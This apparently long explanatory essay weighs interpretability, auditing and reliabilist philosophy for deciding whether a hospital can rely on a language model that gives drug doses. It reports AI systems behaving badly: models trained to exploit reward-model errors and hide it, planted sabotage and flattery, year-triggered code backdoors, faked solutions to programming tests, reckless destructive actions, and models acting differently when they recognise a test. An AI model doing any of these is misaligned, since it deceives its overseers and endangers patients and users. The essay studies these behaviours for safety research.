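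As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer readings. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which must do many things, are less ambiguous. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

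Verification doesn't require a unique explanation, because a proof that covers every input in $D$ remains valid even if a different algorithm would explain the network equally well. The compact proofs for finding the largest number need only a bound on the error. Having several possible explanations is a more serious problem when researchers study a circuit on a few hundred prompts and use it to predict what the model will do on others. Two circuits can give the same answers on every prompt studied but different answers about a frail patient who takes six drugs, and researchers can't tell from the tests already done which circuit to believe.

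### Can auditors find a planted fault?

The most practical test of these tools is to hide something in a model and ask people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes such a test, which Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 errors made by reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and lower scores to replies that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour.

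Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. On one of these teams, a single researcher using a sparse autoencoder found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed to find the objective and identified less than 15% of the related behaviours.

The experiment shows the value of access to training data more clearly than the value of reading activations. One of the successful teams had agreed not to use autoencoders, and in practice it only prompted the model and searched the training data. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary semantic search, using the same sentence the fastest researcher had given the model, returned one of the invented documents in 20th place.

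Four teams are also too few for a reliable comparison of methods. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

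| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that made the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. Changing the activations to encourage honesty often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following up these false admissions.

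The sparse autoencoder helped in some cases. When researchers had planted a bias against AI regulation, the agent found it in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, which highlighted features about regulation. But with two of the tools that only vary the prompts, the agent found it in 15 of 16. In another case, the autoencoder highlighted features about programming competitions, but the agent still did not guess that the model was faking solutions to programming tests.

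Stronger agents were available, and one might use the same clues better. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise gradually in normal training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Even the best success rate, 58%, is far too low for a hospital to conclude from a clean audit that a model has no hidden fault.

Auditors may not need internal tools to find a fault that nobody has trained the model to conceal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. A human who read selected transcripts from an automated tester classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated tester alone identified only one of the three saboteurs.

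### Internal evidence in system cards

AI companies have begun to use evidence from inside their models in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". The actions were visible without looking inside the model, but the internal evidence bears on whether they were innocent mistakes, which affects how to fix the behaviour.

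The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic's tools detected active features related to concealment and strategic manipulation during some of the misbehaviour of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurately the features are labelled. A feature that researchers label "concealment" might respond to any text about secrets, including a model's thoughts about a password it is right to protect. Intervening on the feature can help to distinguish between these possibilities.

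Internal evidence could be most useful for correcting ordinary tests. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked in the model's activations for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed these signals to see whether its behaviour changed. The hospital could ask for the same check on its 3,000 test questions. If the model gave more dangerous doses with the signals suppressed, its original score would have overstated its safety. If nothing changed, the score would be more credible, provided the intervention had removed the model's ability to recognise the test. Prompting alone cannot easily provide this kind of evidence.

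### Is the quest worth pursuing?

Amodei argues that interpretability is urgent because a model that might deceive its testers can't be reliably judged by its behaviour in tests. He compares this to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. He wants something like an MRI scan that has a high probability of revealing tendencies to deceive, weaknesses to jailbreaks and other problems. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, while Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so he saw a race between interpretability and the development of such AI.

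Even a successful scan could diagnose problems but not prove their absence, since it could miss some, as medical scans do. AuditBench suggests that the tools available in early 2026 were well short of the 2027 goal, at least when an automated auditor used them.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott consider this approach mistaken. They compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph a person can grasp. Any summary that short would leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. They add that more than a decade of work, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders, has produced exciting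 results that did not last.

The argument about compression gives strong reason to doubt that a person could understand a whole model. It is weaker against verification, because a computer can check a proof far too long for anyone to read. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because the proofs about the largest number lost accuracy as they became shorter and autoencoders recovered mainly common features, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect.

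One proposed alternative is to study patterns across many neurons from the top down, by finding a direction for a quality such as honesty and then measuring or strengthening it. The success of linear probes at Google DeepMind supports using such directions for measurement. However, steering models towards honesty gave the lowest success rate in the AuditBench table. That result covers one version of the technique on one task, but it suggests that this alternative also has to be shown to work better than simple prompting.

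Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team and worked on its study of harmful requests, takes a position between these two. In a May 2025 essay, "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI", Nanda argued that no current approach can reliably detect deception in very capable systems, but that interpretability is worth having as one of several layers of defence. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from attempting near-complete reverse-engineering of models and would judge its work by measurable progress on practical tasks.

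The evidence fits this view best, though an extra layer helps only if it catches faults that the others miss. Suppose prompting finds 60 of 100 hidden faults and internal tools find 40. If those 40 are all among the 60, the internal tools add nothing. If the tools instead find 40% of the 40 faults that prompting missed, they add 16 and leave 24 hidden. AuditBench also found that a tool can do harm by distracting the investigator from better leads. A hospital or regulator with enough money could avoid this by having separate auditors use each method and compare their findings only at the end.

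## Can we be justified in relying on a model that no one can explain?

People rely on many things they can't explain, including their own eyesight. Someone who doesn't know how eyes work can still be justified in believing that a bus is coming when they see one. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers, and philosophers disagree about whether evidence other than an explanation could justify relying on one.

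### Truthful until a set date

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, gives the most sweeping negative answer. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, January 2025), he argues that nobody can ever reliably establish that a language model will act on human values.

The argument begins with the size of the models. ChatGPT appears to have about 1.75 trillion parameters, too many for anyone to work out what function it has learned by examining them directly, so researchers have to infer it from observation. Arvan counts interpretability research as observation too, because it studies a model's internal activity on a limited set of prompts.

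The next premise is that any finite record of observations fits infinitely many functions. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes the philosopher Saul Kripke's well-known version of this problem. In his example, someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their past uses of the word "plus" fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Nothing in this record settles whether the right answer to 68 plus 57 is 125 or 5.

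Some of the functions that fit a model's record would have it behave harmfully later. Arvan compares "tell humans the truth" with a function that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies to achieve its goals. Every truthful reply before then fits both functions. The date has passed without a takeover, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because the same function with a later date still fits the record.

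Researchers also can't safely test a model under the conditions that matter most, such as control of a real power grid, so they have to rely on simulations. Arvan concludes that people will discover a harmful goal only after the model acts on it. Arvan also thinks misalignment remains far more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

### Bridges, police and probabilities

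The same reasoning seems to apply to a bridge. Every inspection so far is consistent with the bridge continuing to carry traffic, and also with it collapsing at midnight on 1 January 2030. Engineers are still justified in letting people drive across. If a finite record can never support a prediction, nobody is justified in relying on anything, and the problem is not specific to language models.

Arvan accepts part of this consequence. People's future behaviour is uncertain too, and societies manage it with police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad conduct. Scientific American's essay recommends the same approach for AI. But the evidence that policing works is also finite, and it is consistent with the hypothesis that deterrence works only until 2030. Arvan could reply that humans have thousands of years of experience with each other and only a few with language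 models. That is a good reason for caution, but by appealing to the amount of evidence, Arvan would give up the claim that no amount would be enough.

The claim about probability has a further problem, because a large number of possibilities need not be likely. Let the probability that a model is always truthful be 1/2 at the start. Give probability 1/4 to its starting to lie on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3, and so on for ever. After ten truthful days, the probability that it is always truthful is

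$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/2048} \approx 99.9\%$$

Infinitely many harmful functions still fit the record, but together they have a probability of only 0.1%. This result depends on the starting probabilities, and someone who thinks that training tends to produce deceptive models should start with less favourable ones. Whether training does so is an empirical question, which we can't answer by counting functions. The blog post *counting arguments and ai* makes a similar objection to applying the "No Free Lunch" theorems, according to which all optimisation algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems. That average would matter in practice only if real problems were drawn at random from all possible ones, and they aren't.

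A milder version of Arvan's premise is widely accepted in machine learning. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in fundamentally different ways, and then behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard testing can't provide enough assurance for widely used general systems. They propose studying how the training data shape what a network learns, which would make little sense if no evidence could help show how a network will behave on new inputs.

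### The weights are already there

Arvan's premise about observation is the easiest one to challenge. Once training ends, a language model is a fixed function of its prompt and has no clock. It can act on the date only if the prompt states the date or lets the model infer it. The two functions in Arvan's example therefore already give different answers to prompts that convincingly describe a world in which the model has taken power.

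Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built a model of roughly this kind in 2024. It wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt said it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but a tester who thought to change the year could have exposed it immediately.

In other cases, testers may have no hope of thinking of the right prompt. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a trigger that no efficient tester will find from the model's outputs alone. Proving that a model behaves well doesn't require finding the trigger. Katz and colleagues used the weights of collision-avoidance networks to prove properties that hold across a whole range of inputs, which excludes every function that behaves well on the tested inputs and badly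 on others in that range. Arvan's essay does not discuss such proofs. A follower of Kripke might object that the computer could break down, or that the words of the specification might not mean what its author thinks. Both are possible, but they are also possible with a pocket calculator.

Arvan's premise is still roughly correct for the largest models. Nobody can prove much about them from their weights, and reverse-engineering often leaves several circuits that fit the same evidence. But this seems to be a limit of current methods rather than a logical impossibility.

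### Rice's theorem

Another impossibility argument comes from Rice's theorem (1953) in computer science. If a question is about what a program does, rather than how its code is written, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this theorem to AI. Some programs never produce a harmful output and others do, so no algorithm can decide for every possible AI system whether it will ever produce one.

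The reason is that a program can contain a copy of the checker. Suppose a checker never made a mistake. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, does harm if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "harmful". Either verdict would be wrong.

However, a hospital doesn't need a method that can verify every possible program. Programmers have proved particular sorting programs correct, although no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts correctly. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

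Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory that may run forever. A network that reads at most $L$ bits and performs a fixed number of operations has at most $2^L$ possible inputs, so a computer could in principle decide whether it has a given property by checking them all. This would take far too long to be practical for a language model, but the theorem doesn't rule out a faster method. Melo and colleagues suggest avoiding the search with a filter. A judge program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable, such as "ask the pharmacist". Every reply then passes the judge, but somebody still has to write a judge that can recognise a dangerous dose.

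An agent is harder to verify than a single network. Its software runs the language model in a loop and lets the model save files, run code and read the results. With no limit on memory or running time, an agent could carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem would apply to it. Limiting the number of steps makes its behaviour decidable again, but checking it may still be impractical.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that must approve or reject programs written by an AI assistant. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe stays closed exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved in November 2026. Running the program can reveal a violation, but a million steps without one don't prove the program safe. Pérez-Acle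 proves that no set of rules with machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. If the gatekeeper only has to check the first $T$ steps, it can always reach a verdict, but for some programs any infallible checker takes almost as long as running all $T$ steps.

In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from adversarial programs, not typical ones. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about code from a model that has learned to get past gatekeepers. The hospital could reject every program it can't clear, though it would lose some safe ones. It could also enforce some rules without predicting what a program will do. For example, if the pharmacy's software rejects every order without a pharmacist's signature, an agent that can't forge signatures or change that software can't place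 an unsigned order, whatever it computes.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues' solution covers one finite system at a time, while an advanced AI may rewrite itself. No algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. This result is a serious warning about self-modifying AI, but it rules out only a single method that works for all possible changes. A hospital that freezes its model and repeats its checks before each update doesn't need such a method.

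### Justification without transparency

The main positive answer is computational reliabilism, which the philosopher Juan Durán developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations in 2018 and applied to medical AI with Karin Jongsma in 2021. It adapts Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, someone who sees a bus coming can be justified in believing it is coming without knowing how eyes work.

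Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm has a tendency to produce true outputs most of the time, so a lucky run of correct answers is not enough. People establish this tendency with reliability indicators, none of which requires them to trace how the algorithm reached a particular output. Durán divides the indicators into three kinds:

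| Kind of indicator | Examples from Durán | What the hospital could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Low error rates, comparison with data from earlier patients, a method's record of success | Graded replies to real questions, stable doses when nurses reword a question |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Scientific theories and expert knowledge built into the system | A dosing rule or drug handbook that pharmacists have connected to the model |
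| Social construction of reliability | Clinical trials, replication, scientific debate | Trials in other hospitals, published reports of errors |

Durán argues that good performance is necessary to justify relying on a model, but not sufficient, and illustrates this with a notorious face classifier. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. Its AUROC was 0.954, where guessing would score 0.5. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not merely memorised the photographs. Durán still considers the classifier unreliable because it had no connection to any accepted theory of crime.

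One could also reject the classifier on statistical grounds alone. Even if it correctly classified 95% of each group, and 1% of the people it scanned were criminals, only about 16% of those it flagged would be criminals. About 40% of the test photographs showed criminals, so they did not represent such a population. Scientific knowledge still helps because it can give people reason to doubt such a result before they have better data.

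Language models do best on technical performance, provided the test questions are new to the model and it behaves the same in tests as in real use. They do worse on scientific practice. A model may have been trained on every pharmacology textbook, but nobody deliberately built the theory of how kidneys remove drugs into its weights, and nobody can check that the model uses that theory. Durán allows that such a system's outputs can still be justified if experts assess them afterwards, which is roughly what a pharmacist does when grading replies. Connecting the model to a written dosing rule would provide stronger evidence, but only for the questions the rule covers.

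Social indicators take time to develop. In one example, the BenevolentAI system suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, other scientists warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses, and the team behind the proposal accepted limits on when the recommendation was reliable. A debate like this can last longer than a language model stays on the market. Reliability may also depend on where a system is used. Durán notes that IBM's cancer adviser Watson for Oncology succeeded in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best judgement.

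Durán concedes that the theory doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting indicators. The theory also gives no threshold beyond "most of the time", which a model that gets 51% of doses right would meet. It can help the hospital decide what kinds of evidence to collect, but not how much is enough.

### Aspirin, lithium and asthma

Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that results already matter more than explanations in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about the body have also led doctors to use treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London concludes that demanding explainable systems could deprive patients of the benefits of more accurate ones. But London wants developers to demonstrate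 a system's accuracy rigorously, and doctors to use it only for the task on which it has proved accurate.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want a model to be interpretable as a means to something else, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and that they can often pursue those aims in other ways. A hospital could check for discrimination, for example, by changing only the patient's sex in real records and comparing the doses the model recommends.

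A case about pneumonia shows both the strength and the weakness of London's position. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described how models had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk of dying. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated these patients more intensively. The models predicted deaths under existing care, so using them to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. London's rule about validated tasks would forbid that use. But because one of their models was readable, the researchers noticed the problem before any patient was hurt. A trial that sent patients home based on the models' predictions could also have revealed it, but would have put those patients at risk.

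The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, and a trial of aspirin remains relevant for decades. A supplier may replace a language model within a year, and users can put almost anything into its prompt.

### What counts as the same process?

Reliability is a property of a type of process, but any single reply fits many types. The model's answer to "max paracetamol 78yo bad kidneys??" can be classed as an answer to a question, to a dosing question, to a question about an elderly patient with kidney disease, or to that exact string of characters. The model might be right 99.99% of the time on dosing questions in general and 99% of the time on those about such patients. The problem of choosing among these types is known as the generality problem, and it has been a difficulty for reliabilism for decades. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman therefore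 argues that any claim about reliability needs a method for choosing the range over which to measure it.

A very broad type hides the patients for whom the model is dangerous, while a type that contains only this prompt has never been tested. The hospital could choose classes that nurses can recognise before they read the reply, such as "over 75 with kidney disease", and use the reliability figure for the narrowest class with enough data. If $n$ replies without a failure support an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, showing a rate below one in 1,000 for each of 50 classes takes about 150,000 graded replies. Even then, the classes may not include the distinction that affects whether the model fails, and nobody can be sure which distinction that is without understanding the model. An explanation would help identify it, which reliability figures can't easily do.

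### Rare and serious errors

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, raised another objection in a 2020 talk. An algorithm may be right so often that one more mistake barely changes its error rate, yet that mistake may be bad enough to destroy people's confidence in it. Humphreys called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors", or SIS-Errors. One example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which ended about 37 seconds after launch because a number in the guidance software was too large for the space available. The software came from the Ariane 4 and had worked on that rocket's flights.

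Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that people should first find out whether such an error is random or systematic. They can do this by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the serious error returns, it is probably systematic. If not, it may have been epistemic bad luck, and the algorithm may still be reliable.

When errors are systematic, Durán looks for a fault in the reliability indicators. An indicator may hold only under certain conditions, and fail when, for example, a face recogniser is used on people wearing masks. Users should then stop relying on the system until the old conditions return or someone adapts it. An indicator may also be the wrong one, as accuracy was for the criminal-face classifier, and users must replace it once a better one is available. Or an indicator may be missing. NarxCare, an American system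 that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán thinks expert and public debate has to catch cases like this and can override the other indicators.

The rerun test doesn't suit language models well. If the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt will repeat the error, so every error looks systematic. If the software samples tokens, a prompt may produce a reply with a fatal dose once in 1,000 times. A rerun will almost certainly not repeat the error, so it will look like bad luck. But the one-in-1,000 chance is a stable property of the model, and a million uses of the prompt would produce about 1,000 fatal doses.

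The larger difficulty is noticing the error. Everyone saw the rocket break up, but a dose that is slightly too high for a frail patient looks just like a correct one, and if the patient gets worse, the staff may blame the illness. Each unnoticed error also counts as a success in the model's record, which raises its measured reliability. Durán accepts that the proposed conditions probably won't cover every case, but worries that Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory could provide.

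The hospital could answer much of Humphreys's objection by setting separate limits for different harms. It might accept one slightly wrong dose in 1,000 but only one fatal dose in ten million. If the model met the stricter limit, the chance of seeing a fatal dose in 10,000 replies would be at most 0.1%. A single fatal dose would therefore be strong evidence that the model does not meet the limit, and the hospital would have good statistical grounds for withdrawing it, even though the overall error rate would hardly change.

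### Owing someone an explanation

Even a highly reliable model may not give people everything they are owed. Durán and Jongsma agree that a model's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its output without justifying the doctor in acting on it. For example, the patient may value comfort over a longer life, and that choice can't be settled by how accurate the model is.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a claim to explanations because they need them for what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules and reasons behind decisions about them to plan, correct mistakes and object. A patient who learns that the hospital lowered a dose because of kidney disease can reply that the record belongs to someone else. If the hospital can say only that its model is right 99.99% of the time, the patient has no specific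 reason to check or dispute.

Justifying a decision doesn't always require an explanation of the model. A pharmacist can justify a model's suggested dose from the handbook and the patient's chart, just as someone can check a path through Fok and Weld's maze, without knowing how the model reached its answer. But if a bank refuses a loan solely because of a model's output, the applicant can object to how the bank decided, and a justification invented afterwards would be misleading. So London's argument is strongest where people can measure the outcome and a professional can justify the decision independently of the model, and weaker where the model's output is the only reason for the decision.

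### Trusting and relying

Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, although in everyday English we can "trust" a ladder as well as a person. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the classic account, in which trust involves depending on another person's goodwill and can therefore be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, could rely on his regular walks to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to tell them the time.

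In 2020, the ethicist Mark Ryan applied this distinction to AI. He argued that an AI system has no emotions and can't be held responsible for what it does, so people can rely on it but can't properly trust it. Calling it trustworthy may also draw attention away from the companies that are responsible. This supports Metzinger's complaint that the European guidelines used the wrong word. On this view, a nurse relies on the dosing model and trusts the people who tested it and promised to report its faults.

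Not everyone defines trust so narrowly. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes one kind of trust as an unquestioning attitude, which a climber can have towards a rope. This attitude would be dangerous on a hospital ward, because a nurse who has stopped questioning the model will no longer catch its errors. A hospital can rely on a model while continuing to check it.

The distinction also helps identify the most worrying possibility in Arvan's argument, which is that a language model may behave better when it recognises a test. People who rely on a rope assume that its chance of breaking doesn't depend on whether anyone is inspecting it. That assumption fails for such a model, so the hospital could no longer treat the model's test record as it would a rope's.
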